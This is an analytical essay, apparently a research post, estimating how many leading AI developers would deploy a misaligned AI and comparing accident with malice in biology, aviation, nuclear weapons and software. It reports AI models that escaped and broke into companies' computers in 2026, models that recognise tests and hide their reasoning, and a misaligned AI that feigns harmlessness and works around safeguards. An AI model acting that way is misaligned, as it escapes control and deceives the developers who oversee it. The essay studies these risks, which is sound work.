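Anthropic's critics include people who want AI development to stop and people who want it to go faster. More than a thousand of them have signed *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which the Center for AI Safety organised in November 2026. The signers accuse Anthropic of racing to build self-improving AI first while warning that it could escape human control, and of using its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff. They conclude that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company" and that people should reject its "reckless attempt to amass power". The next day Anthropic sold shares to the public for the first time, raising more than $81 billion, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #86*.

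The signers agree that Anthropic's conduct doesn't match its warnings, but they disagree about how dangerous AI is. They include Nate Soares, who expects superintelligence built with current methods to kill everyone, and Guillaume Verdon, who as "Beff Jezos" is a figurehead of the movement to accelerate AI. Others have their own AI companies, such as Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face and Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI.

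Amodei had answered much the same charge a few weeks earlier by arguing for a race to the top, in which a careful company at the frontier makes the others more careful. If that happens, warning about AI while building it is consistent. The evidence that it does happen is mixed. OpenAI slowed Astra in August, around the time Anthropic was saying that its own most capable models required no pause as long as it followed its safeguards. Anthropic may have helped create the expectation that OpenAI met, but OpenAI set the more cautious example that month.

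The statement matters less for estimating the size of the reckless residual than its wording suggests. In the statement, "reckless" describes an attempt to gain power, and a company can seek power without being willing to deploy a model that it has good reason to think is misaligned.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that even the more cautious AI companies are reckless. They think Anthropic is judged favorably because it is compared with other AI companies, and that no normal industry would praise a firm for restraint while its chief executive admitted to endangering billions of lives. They say that if Anthropic believes it must continue because others will, it should be begging world leaders to stop everyone.

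Their argument depends on two separate judgements, that the probability of catastrophe is very high and that no company is entitled to run such a risk. Someone who accepts only the second would call a company reckless even if the probability were 10 per cent, though someone with Bostrom's view of the benefits might not. Calling all frontier development reckless is therefore not evidence about which developers would stop if they found clear signs of misalignment.

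### From weak models to strong ones

A developer can have a strict risk threshold and still release many flawed models, as long as the chance of catastrophe from each is tiny. Its lapses with these models therefore do not necessarily show what it would do with a dangerous one. METR agrees with Anthropic that the risk has been low so far. Anthropic's use of Claude in 2026, despite known faults, is compatible with refusing to use a later model that has the same faults and a 10 per cent chance of ending civilization.

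A company's present conduct is a better guide to how it will check for problems. A company that missed a gap for eleven months will check stronger models with the same people, tools and habits unless it changes them. Both companies did tighten their procedures after the summer's escapes, and companies probably learn most from incidents like these, which frightened people without killing anyone.

Stronger models will make the checking harder, though. If they recognise tests and hide their reasoning, as Mills's sources say the most advanced ones sometimes do, a developer could improve its methods every year and still fall behind the models it is checking. It could also lower its estimate of the risk because the earlier warning signs had disappeared.

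Competition also discourages caution. In early 2026 the US Defense Department cut its use of Claude and labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to give way on safety grounds. Hours later OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026). OpenAI said it shared many of Anthropic's concerns. But rivals could see that Anthropic had lost a customer by refusing and had not kept AI out of the department.

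The rewards are also growing. Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast in autumn 2026 as a year earlier, even though Amodei had been calling for the industry to slow down (ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026)). A company valued at $1.5 trillion because investors expect further progress would find it very expensive to announce that it could not safely use its next model.

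Developers may eventually become more cautious as the danger grows, because executives don't want to die and investors don't want to lose everything, but only if they believe in the danger at the time. Nearly every developer would probably stop if there were clear evidence that an AI was planning to take over, but many would continue if the only signs were a few odd test results and a worried safety team, and a rival was three months behind.

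### The reckless share

This estimate covers the second, harder case, in which a careful developer would have found serious warnings but no proof. It is the share of the ten leading developers that would deploy a dangerously misaligned AI in that case, either internally or externally. It excludes blameless mistakes.

A reasonable range is 20 to 80 per cent, or between two and eight of the ten.

The lower figure assumes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind would all hold back. Of the other seven developers, xAI, Meta, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba did badly in the earlier grading. If two of those five went ahead and no other developer did, the share would be 20 per cent. It would be much lower only if almost all of the five had good safeguards that they have never made public, or leaders who would stop on ambiguous evidence while their competitors carried on. That is possible, but little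 in their records supports it.

The upper figure starts from METR's doubt that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Anthropic ranked first in the summer index, so if it would miss or explain away the warnings, most of the other companies probably would too. The upper figure is below 100 per cent because companies have sometimes made real sacrifices over lesser dangers, as OpenAI did with Astra, and because some have staff who would resist or go to the press.

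These limits are judgements, and people with firm views will want to change them. Yudkowsky and Soares would presumably put the share close to 100 per cent. Someone who expects misalignment to be obvious would put it near zero, but the summer's escapes are a reason to doubt that. Models broke into real companies' computers, and the developers responded by pausing some evaluations, improving their security and releasing more models within weeks.

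The range also applies only to these ten. If falling costs let hundreds of organisations build a dangerous AI, the newcomers, which nobody has graded yet, may have smaller safety teams and less to lose.

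## Accident and malice in other hazardous technologies

Torres thinks far more people could cause an existential disaster by accident than are likely to cause one on purpose. No such disaster has happened, so nobody can test the claim directly. But biology, aviation and nuclear weapons all have long histories of smaller disasters and near misses. In biology and aviation, accidents far outnumber deliberate attacks. Accidents have also killed more people in both fields, but by a smaller margin, and that margin depends on a few disputed cases.

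### Laboratory escapes and deliberate releases

*High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016* (Manheim and Lewis, 2022) lists 71 incidents involving pathogens that could be used as weapons or that need similar safeguards. Only six were deliberate, and four of those are allegations, some much stronger than others, against the governments of Rhodesia, South Africa, Iraq and North Korea. The other two are a failed anthrax attack by Aum Shinrikyo and the American anthrax letters of 2001. In 1984, followers of the guru Rajneesh gave 751 people salmonella, and none of them died. The list leaves out this attack because the attackers wanted to incapacitate people and used a milder germ.

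The table shows the main cases from this list and from *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* by Dhawan, Pan-ngum and colleagues (2026).

| Event | Likely cause | Harm | What is in dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| H1N1 influenza, 1977 | Accident | Millions infected | The origin and the death toll |
| Anthrax in Rhodesia, late 1970s | Deliberate release by the government | Thousands infected, at least 82 dead | Whether the outbreak was natural |
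| Anthrax at Sverdlovsk, 1979 | Accident at a Soviet weapons plant | 66 dead officially, about 105 according to witnesses | The death toll |
| Equine encephalitis in Venezuela and Colombia, 1995 | Possibly a laboratory escape | At least 100,000 cases, about 300 dead | The origin |
| Anthrax letters, 2001 | Deliberate | 22 infected, 5 dead | The suspect died before he could stand trial |
| SARS in Beijing, 2004 | Accident | 11 cases, 1 dead | How one student caught it |
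| Foot-and-mouth disease at Pirbright, 2007 | Accident | 278 animals infected, 1,578 slaughtered | Which of two neighbouring facilities was at fault |
| Brucellosis in Lanzhou, 2019 | Accident at a vaccine factory | 10,528 infected, no reported deaths | The full number of cases |

Excluding the 1977 influenza, the accidents on Manheim and Lewis's list killed about 110 people and the deliberate releases killed at least 87. The death tolls are close even though the list has about eleven accidents for every deliberate release. Sverdlovsk accounts for most of the accidental deaths and Rhodesia for most of the deliberate ones. Without those two events, accidents killed about ten people and deliberate releases about five.

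The 1977 influenza pandemic could outweigh every other case. An H1N1 strain that had disappeared in 1957 came back in China and the Soviet Union and spread around the world. It closely matched viruses from 1949 and 1950, as though it had been stored frozen since then. Many samples were also sensitive to temperature, which is typical of work on live vaccines. Manheim and Lewis think people almost certainly introduced the virus, through a laboratory leak, a vaccine trial or even a deliberate release. The World Health Organization ruled out a laboratory origin in 1978, after talking to Soviet and Chinese researchers. Estimates of the death toll run as high as 700,000, although in the United States this flu killed a smaller share of the population than seasonal flu usually does.

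A WHO advisory group considers natural spillover from animals the best-supported explanation for the origin of COVID-19, but it cannot exclude a laboratory accident because it has not received all the information it asked for. If a laboratory accident did cause the pandemic, that accident killed millions of people, far more than any known attack.

Most laboratory accidents harm only laboratory workers, if anyone. *Determinants of fatalities and secondary transmission in laboratory pathogen incidents, 1900-2025* (Dhawan, Lim and colleagues) covers 1,126 incidents, of which 81 were fatal and 148 led to outbreaks of at least five cases. *Risk factors and mitigation strategies of laboratory-acquired infections* (Dhawan, Muluneh and colleagues, 2025) counts 712 reported infections since 2000, with eight deaths in research laboratories and five in clinical ones.

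These counts are certainly too low. An earlier review of the medical literature found only three of Manheim and Lewis's 71 incidents, and many of the others are public only because a group called the Sunshine Project asked universities for their records. Attackers also hide their work, and Aum's work with anthrax might still be unknown if police had not investigated the cult after its sarin attack. Manheim and Lewis are moderately confident that laboratory infections are the most common kind of incident, but think it much less likely that these infections are the most worrying kind.

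Canada is one of the few countries with a measured rate of laboratory accidents. Tran, Gauthier and colleagues (2025), in *Surveillance of laboratory exposures to human pathogens and toxins, Canada, 2024*, report 71 confirmed exposures affecting 132 people, a rate of 67.5 exposures per 1,000 licences. At that rate, a licence holder would have one exposure about every 15 years on average.

Attacks are so rare that any estimate of their rate is little more than a guess. A researcher quoted by Transformer says there have been fewer than a couple of dozen biological attacks in all of history. The FBI concluded that the anthrax letters came from a scientist at a US biodefence laboratory, who had the necessary training and a supply of the bacteria. Since then, American law has required background checks for people who handle the most dangerous pathogens, a group of very roughly 10,000. If the group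 had been that size throughout, one attack in 25 years would mean one per 250,000 person-years. The true rate could easily be several times higher or lower.

"Accident" also covers both bad luck and recklessness. In 2011, an Australian researcher caught dengue from a mosquito in a laboratory despite wearing the right protective equipment. In 2003, a Taiwanese military scientist hurrying to catch a flight cleaned up a leaking bag of SARS waste without proper protection, then carried the infection to a conference in Singapore. At Pirbright, the drains were known to be damaged long before the virus leaked from them, but nobody had repaired them. The mosquito bite was bad luck, but the other two cases look like recklessness or negligence. *Biorisk Management in High-Containment Laboratories* cites a finding that 69.3 per cent of 309 cases between 2000 and 2021 involved procedural errors by staff,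 so bad luck is probably not the usual explanation.

The Sverdlovsk anthrax leak is harder to classify because it was an accident in a program that prepared for deliberate killing. Workers carelessly removed a clogged filter without replacing it, but the plant was growing anthrax for missiles, in violation of an international treaty. The American biological weapons program, which ended before that treaty, also had accidents, with 423 infections among its own staff between 1943 and 1969.

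### Pilot error and pilot suicide

Airliners offer a better test, because investigators examine almost every crash and the number of deaths is seldom in doubt. According to Bloomberg data published by Insurance Journal (2022), accidents on Western-built jets killed 5,005 people from 2001 to 2010 and 1,858 in the following decade. No airline pilot is thought to have crashed on purpose in the first of those decades. In the second, three probably did, killing 422 people:

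- 33 on a Mozambican airliner in 2013
- 239 on Malaysia Airlines Flight 370 in 2014
- 150 on a Germanwings flight in 2015

The share of deaths caused by pilots crashing deliberately therefore rose from zero to about 19 per cent. The official inquiry into the Malaysian case found that someone had probably flown the plane off course on purpose, but did not establish who or why. If that crash was an accident, the share was about 8 per cent.

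The share rose, as we would expect if safety work removes error but not malice. Better equipment and training cut accidental deaths by 63 per cent, but they do little to stop a pilot who wants to crash. It is less clear that deliberate crashes have become more common. There were also three suspected cases in the 1990s, then none for more than ten years, and with so few cases, a gap followed by a cluster may be chance.

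More recent crashes could raise or lower the share. In March 2022 a China Eastern jet dived from cruising height, killing 132 people. Fortune (2022) reported that the jet's flight recorders pointed to an intentional dive, and AeroTime's *China Eastern 737 crash* reports that data from American investigators also suggest a deliberate act. If the crash was deliberate, then deliberate crashes killed more people than accidents did between the start of 2021 and June 2022. Accidents had killed more by the end of 2024, after a Jeju Air jet crashed while landing in South Korea that December, killing 179 people.

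The biggest unresolved case is the Air India crash of June 2025, which killed 260 people. According to The Week's *One year of Air India tragedy* (2026), the plane lost power after its fuel switches moved to "cutoff" just after take-off. According to Xinhua's *Indian gov't says no defects found in fuel switch* (2026), investigators have so far found no defect in the switches' locking mechanism, but that does not establish whether anyone moved them, or why. According to Mehta, in *Air India AI 171 Crash*, the Indian government has told the Supreme Court that the final report is nearly complete and asked for another two to three weeks. Until the report is published, these deaths should not be counted as either accident or malice.

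The trend also depends on counting only pilots. The hijackers of September 11, 2001 killed nearly 3,000 people, about five times as many as the worst aviation accident, the collision of two jumbo jets at Tenerife in 1977. If we include these deaths, deliberate acts caused more than a third of the deaths in the first decade, so the share did not clearly rise in the second. Learmount's *Risks to airline passengers are changing* counts 374 deaths from deliberate acts on airliners in 2015, more than twice as many as from accidents, but a bomb on a Russian-bound jet probably caused 224 of them.

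Airlines responded to September 11 by fitting cockpit doors that hijackers could not force. The locks on those doors also made it easier for a pilot to crash a plane deliberately, because he could keep his colleagues out, as the pilots in the Mozambican and Germanwings crashes did.

Deliberate crashes make up a much smaller share of incidents. Smithsonian Magazine's *Suicide by Airplane* cites a finding that pilots probably caused 24 of 7,244 fatal aviation accidents on purpose between 1993 and 2012, or 0.33 per cent. Most of those must have involved small aircraft, in which a suicidal pilot may be the only person on board, whereas an airline pilot who crashes deliberately kills everyone on the plane.

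Airline pilots hold licences and pass regular medical examinations, but 4 to 8 per cent say in surveys that they have contemplated suicide, a rate similar to the general population's. The Germanwings co-pilot's doctors had diagnosed psychotic depression and recommended hospital treatment weeks before the crash. Even so, an expert panel advising the US aviation regulator found "no convincing evidence" that screening for suicidal tendencies would prevent such crashes. Many pilots who are ill hide it for fear of losing their jobs, and most of the pilots who caused such crashes gave no warning to colleagues or family.

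If there were about 300,000 airline pilots in the 2010s, three deliberate crashes in ten years is a rate of one per million pilots per year, or about one pilot in 33,000 over a 30-year career. That is about thirty times Bostrom's guess of one person in a million for the apocalyptic residual. The comparison makes his guess look more plausible, since these pilots were vetted professionals who killed strangers along with themselves. But they may have cared mainly about their own deaths, and someone who would kill 150 people might not be willing to kill everyone.

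### Nuclear false alarms and theft

No nuclear weapon is known to have gone off by accident or without authority, so there are no deaths from accident and malice to compare. (Castle Bravo was an authorised test.) Most of the known near misses were errors. In November 1979 a simulated Soviet attack from a training exercise appeared on live American warning screens, and in June 1980 a faulty computer chip caused another alarm. In September 1983 Soviet satellites mistook sunlight on clouds for American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly reported a malfunction. In January 1995 a Norwegian research rocket set off an alert that reached President Yeltsin. Historians disagree about how close these incidents came to war, because other people would have had to make further mistakes before anyone launched.

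There is no public record of anyone stealing a working nuclear weapon or trying to launch one without authority, but people have stolen material used to make them. In 1992 Russian police caught an engineer who had taken about 1.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium from his workplace, a little at a time, hoping to sell it. In 2007 armed intruders broke into South Africa's Pelindaba nuclear site, where the government stores such uranium. They fled without any, and nobody has established what they wanted.

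This record does not clearly show that carelessness is the greater danger, because false alarms and malicious insiders faced very different obstacles. Tens of thousands of Americans have worked with nuclear weapons, and the military screens them for reliability, makes them work in pairs and locks many of the weapons with codes. False alarms met no such obstacle until a person looked at the screen. The lack of unauthorised attempts could mean that almost nobody wanted to try, or that those who did could see that they would fail.

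The worst use of nuclear weapons was the US government's deliberate bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, which killed well over 100,000 people. The anthrax in Rhodesia, if it was deliberate, was also official policy. A comparison between careless staff and malicious individuals leaves out the decisions of the people in charge.

### Faulty updates and cyberattacks

Software is the best counterexample to the claim that accidents outweigh attacks. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals. The crash cost large American companies an estimated $5.4 billion. The NotPetya attack of 2017, which Western governments blame on Russian military intelligence, did about $10 billion of damage. It first spread through a hijacked update to Ukrainian accounting software.

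In computing, the largest accident and the largest attack have been similar in size, but attacks happen constantly. Millions of people have the skills to attack a computer, nobody screens them, and many make money from it at little risk to themselves. In biology and aviation, the means are harder to get, and the attacker often dies or goes to prison. Attacks are rare in those fields partly because they are difficult and unrewarding, which may not be true of every malicious use of AI.

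### Applying the comparison to AI

The closest historical parallel to deploying a misaligned AI may be a defective vaccine. In April 1955 the US government, under political pressure, licensed Jonas Salk's polio vaccine within a day. Some batches made by Cutter Laboratories still contained live virus, and as Dhawan and colleagues describe, they left 164 people severely paralysed and killed 10. The vaccine had passed the required tests. But Swedish researchers had already presented evidence that the method of inactivating the virus was unreliable, and regulators, who could not check every dose, relied on the manufacturers. Everyone involved wanted to prevent polio. Officials limited the damage by withdrawing the vaccine before the end of the month, but a developer might not be able to withdraw an AI that had copied itself elsewhere.

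Aviation became safer because each crash killed at most a few hundred people and left investigators with wreckage and recordings to study. If an AI caused devastation on Bostrom's scale, there might be no second attempt, so developers have to learn from smaller failures. People often fail to do so, as laboratory accidents show. A laboratory at the University of New Mexico had an accident with anthrax in 2003 and another accident a year later. At Texas A&M, a professor invented a "foolproof" chamber for experiments with airborne germs, and in 2006 a researcher caught brucellosis while cleaning it. Soviet officials blamed the deaths at Sverdlovsk on contaminated meat, and Boris Yeltsin admitted the truth only thirteen years after the accident.

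Reporting rules seem to reduce misinformation about accidents. Governments must report certain animal diseases within 24 hours and risk trade bans if they delay. Dhawan and colleagues think this is one reason there was less misinformation about Pirbright than about most of the human outbreaks they studied. AI companies disclosed some of the escapes of summer 2026, but a company that reports a failure may lose customers to a rival that hides its own.

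The people in these histories were also mostly trained professionals working under rules developed over decades. Pilots need licences, and so do Canadian laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens. Most countries require no comparable licence to train a powerful AI. Accident rates from mature, regulated industries therefore probably understate the rate to expect in a young industry like AI. But there are only about ten leading AI developers, compared with hundreds of thousands of pilots, so a much higher rate of error per developer could still produce few accidents.

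If alignment methods improve, AI could follow the same path as aviation. Developers would make fewer dangerous mistakes, and deliberate misuse would account for more of the remaining risk. The apocalyptic residual could therefore grow relative to the reckless residual even if nobody became more malicious.

The biggest difference from AI is that aircraft, bombs and viruses have no aims. A virus can spread without help, but it doesn't look for gaps in a quarantine or pretend to be harmless during an inspection. Most faults in an airliner are harmless because several safeguards would have to fail at once to cause harm, which rarely happens by chance. A suicidal pilot can defeat those safeguards by locking the cockpit door and switching off the autopilot. A capable misaligned AI could also deliberately work around its safeguards. Its developer would have made an ordinary mistake, perhaps no worse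 than leaving out a filter, but the consequences could be more like those of an insider attack.

This is true only of an AI that can plan well enough to get around the safeguards. A weaker system's mistakes would look more like ordinary software faults, which are frequent, usually small and repairable.

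## From the number of actors to the chance of catastrophe

To compare the reckless residual with the apocalyptic residual, we have to combine the number of capable actors with the chance that any one of them causes a catastrophe. For example, ten developers who often make mistakes may cause fewer accidents than 300,000 pilots who rarely do.

### One is enough

Suppose N actors could each cause a catastrophe, and each has the same probability p of doing so within some period, such as a decade. This is the per-actor probability. Each actor gets through the decade without causing a catastrophe with probability 1 − p. If the actors are independent, so that what one of them does tells us nothing about the others, all of them get through it with probability (1 − p)^N. The chance that at least one causes a catastrophe is therefore

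1 − (1 − p)^N

In Torres's example of accidental doom, 500 of the world's 10 billion people have a doomsday button, and each has a 1 per cent chance of pressing it by mistake in any decade. The chance that nobody presses it in a decade is 0.99^500, or about 0.7 per cent, so the chance of doom is about 99 per cent. The chance of doom passes 50 per cent after about 17 months.

The result depends heavily on the assumed 1 per cent chance that each person makes a mistake. If that chance were 0.1 per cent, the risk per decade would be 39 per cent, and at 0.01 per cent it would be about 5 per cent. When N × p is well below 1, the risk is close to N × p, so halving the number of people with buttons roughly halves the risk. Halving doesn't help much when N × p is well above 1. With 250 buttons instead of 500, and the original 1 per cent, the risk is still 92 per cent.

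The formula also applies to malice. If one person in a million would press the button on purpose, the chance that the 500 include such a person is only 0.05 per cent, so in this example error is far more dangerous than malice. But if all 10 billion people had buttons, about 10,000 would want to press them, and malice alone would make doom certain.

The number of actors can also change over time. *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* uses the same formula to estimate how long a conspiracy could stay secret when people join or leave and each conspirator has a tiny chance of exposing it, by accident or by blowing the whistle. For AI, the relevant total is the number of developer-years. Ten capable developers over five years make 50 developer-years. If 90 more become capable after the third year, the total is 230. At a per-actor probability of 1 per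 cent a year, this raises the risk over the five years from about 39 per cent to about 90 per cent.

### Comparing the two groups

If p is the share of capable actors who belong to a residual, the formula gives the chance that a group contains at least one member. That chance reaches 50 per cent when

N = ln(0.5) / ln(1 − p)

which is about 0.69/p when p is small. The table uses Bostrom's guess of one in a million for the apocalyptic share and one in ten for the reckless share. Both are illustrations, and one in ten is lower than the 20 to 80 per cent estimated earlier for the ten leading developers.

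| Capable actors | Chance of at least one apocalyptic actor | Chance of at least one reckless actor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001% | 10% |
| 7 | 0.0007% | 52% |
| 20 | 0.002% | 88% |
| 100 | 0.01% | More than 99.9% |
| 693,000 | 50% | Practically 100% |
| 10 million | More than 99.9% | Practically 100% |

A group needs about 693,000 capable actors to have even odds of including an apocalyptic one, but only seven to have slightly better than even odds of including a reckless one. Bostrom similarly argues that a handful of actors able to launch a nuclear first strike would be alarming if the incentives to strike appealed to people with normal motives, but not very alarming if only one in a million such actors would choose to strike.

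The gap would remain even if the guesses contained large errors. If AI developers were a thousand times as likely to be apocalyptic as other people, perhaps because of successionist beliefs, a group of 20 would still have only a 2 per cent chance of including one. Whether we count organisations or people matters more. If each of the 20 developers had 5,000 employees, and every employee could turn the company's AI into a weapon, there would be 100,000 capable actors. Even if they were no more likely to be apocalyptic than other people, there would be a 9.5 per cent chance that at least one was. That is an upper limit at this rate, since most employees could not do it alone.

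A reckless developer causes a catastrophe only if its system is dangerous and everyone else fails to stop it. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that a reckless developer's system is dangerous and a 25 per cent chance that nobody then stops it, which gives a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe. If one developer in ten is reckless, the per-actor probability is 0.5 per cent, and the chance of a catastrophe among 20 developers is 9.5 per cent, assuming the danger is independent from one developer to the next. If the systems are instead either all dangerous and unstoppable or all harmless, the chance is 4.4 per cent, which is the 88 per cent chance that at least one of the 20 developers is reckless multiplied by 5 per cent.

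Apocalyptic actors can fail too, as Aum Shinrikyo did, but if there are enough of them, at least one is likely to succeed even when each has a low chance. If AI gave 100 million people some ability to make a catastrophic pathogen, about 100 of them would be apocalyptic actors. If each had a 1 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 63 per cent, far higher than in either AI example. The reckless residual is the greater danger among 20 developers, but the apocalyptic residual could easily be greater for a technology that reached everyone.

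### The unilateralist's curse

So far we have treated recklessness as a trait that only some developers have. But someone may deploy a dangerous AI even if every developer is careful and wants only what is best for the world. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, imagine that any of twenty countries could cool the planet by spraying sulfate particles into the air. Nineteen decide against it, but one estimates that spraying would do more good than harm and goes ahead, which cools the whole planet.

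Something like this happened with rabbits in Australia. Many people could have introduced them, but there were almost none in the wild until 1859, when the landowner Thomas Austin imported a dozen or two for hunting. He reportedly said that a few rabbits "could do little harm", but their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

The unilateralist's curse resembles the "winner's curse" in auctions, in which the highest bidder has probably overestimated what the item is worth. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, points out that the other bidders may include everyone in the world with an interest in the item. A developer is in a similar position to the highest bidder if it deploys when all its competitors have decided not to.

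In the model that Bostrom and colleagues use, each actor estimates the value of an act and goes ahead if the estimate is positive. The estimates contain independent random errors that follow a bell curve centred on zero. Suppose that deploying a certain AI would do harm equal to one standard deviation of these errors (a measure of their typical size). A developer will deploy only if it overestimates the value by more than one standard deviation, which happens 16 per cent of the time. The chance that at least one developer deploys is about 50 per cent with four developers and 97 per cent (1 − 0.84^20) with 20.

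None of these developers is selfish or biased. If they averaged their 20 estimates, they would almost certainly get the right answer. But the developer with the most optimistic estimate decides what happens, and that estimate tends to get further from the truth as the number of developers grows.

The curse is weaker when the act is worse relative to the errors in developers' estimates. If its value is two standard deviations below zero, the chance that at least one of 20 developers deploys falls to 37 per cent, and at three it is about 3 per cent. Developers could misjudge even something as bad as the end of civilization, because they have to estimate how likely a catastrophe is as well as how bad it would be, and even informed people's estimates differ enormously. When errors are that large, even a huge expected loss may be only one or two standard deviations below zero.

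A developer that deploys because of such an error may have checked carefully and been misled by its evidence. The estimate of the reckless share leaves out blameless mistakes of this kind, so it understates the total risk from well-meaning developers.

In notes to an earlier version of *The Unilateralist's Curse*, Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) point out that a general bias towards optimism raises the risk even with a single actor. General pessimism lowers it, but the risk still grows with the number of actors unless there is a firm limit on how large a mistake can be. If each of the 20 developers in the example were too pessimistic by one standard deviation on average, the chance that at least one would deploy would still be 37 per cent.

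Actors who know about the curse can correct for it, as experienced bidders do by bidding less than they think an item is worth. A developer would have to work out the AI's likely value on the assumption that no other developer's estimate is higher. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that if an act is as likely to be good as bad, each of four actors should go ahead only if its estimate is more than one standard deviation above zero. In the example above, this would reduce the chance that at least one of four developers deploys from 50 to about 9 per cent. The forum post *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* therefore correctly argues that the curse doesn't affect every kind of agent. But to make the correction, developers must know roughly how many others could deploy, and must care more about the common good than about being first.

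The actors could also vote and accept the result even if they still disagree, a policy Bostrom and colleagues summarise as "comply in action, defy in thought." If 20 developers in the example voted, the chance that a majority would wrongly favour deployment would be less than 0.01 per cent, compared with a 97 per cent chance that at least one would deploy if each decided alone.

The main objection is that people who ignored the majority have often been right. Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge this, citing Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most of his colleagues with access to the papers presumably thought he should not. They reply that successful mavericks may be easier to remember than harmful ones, and that people in the past may have been so deferential that some extra unilateral action did good. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* uses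 their concession about the historical record against them.

I think the objection is strong for leaks, inventions and unpopular theories, but weak for catastrophes. We can look back on the record of unilateral action only because none of it ended civilization, and many actions that turned out unexpectedly well would not make up for one that ended it.

### Shared evidence and shared mistakes

The 97 per cent figure assumes that the 20 developers make their mistakes independently. AI companies probably don't, because they use similar training methods and tests, hire one another's staff and sometimes train on the outputs of one another's models. If they all relied on the same faulty safety test, they would be wrong together. Bostrom and colleagues also note that real actors are unlikely to have independent information.

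The next table extends their example by giving each developer's error a shared part and a private part. A correlation of 0 means the errors are entirely private, and 1 means they are identical. The last column gives the effective number of independent actors, which is how many independent developers would produce the same risk.

| Correlation between errors | Chance that at least one of 20 deploys | Effective number of independent actors |
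|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97% | 20 |
| 0.5 | 65% | About 6 |
| 0.9 | 34% | About 2.4 |
| 1 | 16% | 1 |

With perfectly correlated errors, the 20 developers are no more likely to produce a deployment than one developer alone. But the average number who deploy is about three in every row. Independent errors usually lead to a few deployments, while identical errors lead to none 84 per cent of the time and to all 20 developers deploying the rest of the time.

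The second pattern is safer if a single deployment is enough to cause a catastrophe. But when all the developers make the same mistake, none is left to warn the others or help contain the damage, and a vote among them would not correct the mistake.

If 20 developers with independent evidence pooled it and acted on the average, their error would shrink to less than a quarter, and the chance of wrongly deploying would be less than one in 200,000. If they all copied one developer's test instead, that chance would be 16 per cent. The developers would agree in both cases, so agreement among companies is reassuring only if it rests on independent evidence.

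Uncertainty about the reckless share has a similar effect. Suppose the share of developers who are reckless is equally likely to be 1 or 19 per cent. The average is still 10 per cent, but the chance that a group of 20 includes a reckless developer is 58 per cent, compared with 88 per cent if we knew the share was 10 per cent. The chance is lower because, if the true share is low, it is low for all 20 developers.

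Apocalyptic actors are not independent either. They join cults, read the same manifestos and copy earlier attacks. But correlation lowers the risk less in a large group. If the 20 developers in the example were correlated enough to be equivalent to two independent ones, the risk would fall from 97 to 29 per cent. If 1,000 apocalyptic actors, each with a 16 per cent chance of success, formed 100 independent groups whose members succeeded or failed together, at least one group would still almost certainly succeed.

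Correlation also weakens the historical defence of unilateral action. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that the scientists who defied authority over the centuries may all have been betting on the same thing, that science is beneficial. They were right, but one successful bet is much weaker evidence of good judgement than thousands of independent ones.

### Halving each group

Bostrom claims that halving the apocalyptic residual would plausibly reduce the risk from Type-1 vulnerabilities, such as "easy nukes", by only 5 or 10 per cent. He explains his reasoning only briefly, but we can reconstruct it.

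Let M be the number of people in the apocalyptic residual and K the number needed to devastate civilization with some new technology. We don't know K in advance, because we don't know how destructive the technology will be. Bostrom suggests a log-uniform prior, which treats each order of magnitude as about equally likely, so K is about as likely to be between 1 and 10 as between 10 and 100.

In a Type-1 vulnerability, the residual is large enough to make devastation extremely likely, so K is no larger than M. Halving the residual then saves civilization only if K is between M/2 and M. That range covers log₁₀(2), or about 0.30, of an order of magnitude. If K could lie anywhere within D orders of magnitude, halving the residual therefore reduces the risk by

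0.30 / D

The reduction is 10 per cent if D is three orders of magnitude and 5 per cent if it is six, which matches Bostrom's range. If the residual has 8,000 members, as his guess of one in a million implies, D is about 3.9 and the reduction is just under 8 per cent.

Even this may be generous. Bostrom's example is a technology that lets an average person kill at least a million people, and possibly everyone. At a million deaths per attack, about 1,200 attacks would kill 15 per cent of humanity, his threshold for devastation. If a residual of 8,000 lost half its members, the remaining 4,000 could still reach that threshold with one attack each, unless most of the attacks failed.

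The argument doesn't apply to a group of five reckless developers. Bostrom's result depends on a wide range of possible values for K, but here K is 1, because a single deployment of a sufficiently dangerous AI could be enough to cause a catastrophe. The benefit of halving the group depends on how likely each developer is to cause a catastrophe and whether those chances are independent.

Suppose each of the five developers has an independent 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. The risk is 41 per cent with all five, 27 per cent with three and 19 per cent with two. Halving the group removes about a third to a half of the risk, several times as much as in Bostrom's case. If each has a 50 per cent chance, the risk falls from 97 per cent to 88 per cent with three or 75 per cent with two, a smaller proportional reduction. If all five systems share the same flaw, so that either all of them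 would cause a catastrophe or none would, the risk does not fall until the last reckless developer has gone.

If only five actors could cause a catastrophe, it is at least possible to reduce the number who would do so to zero. Regulators can find five companies and talk to their directors, but nobody has a list of the 8,000 people who might destroy a city. Bostrom similarly thinks that where only a few states have the power to cause devastation, it could help a great deal if even some of them became more peaceful, and that this would be easier than changing the minds of almost everyone in the apocalyptic residual. He also thinks closer screening of staff could make a real difference while a dangerous biological technique is confined to specialists in certain laboratories. The relevant difference is therefore the size of the capable group, and the same reasoning would apply to malicious people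 if only five of them had the means.

### Few powerful actors or many weak ones

The calculations so far assume that all capable actors are equally likely to succeed. A government laboratory is much more likely to succeed in making a biological weapon than a student working at home, but there are far more students than governments. Sandberg and Nelson built a model to compare them in *Who Should We Fear More* (2020).

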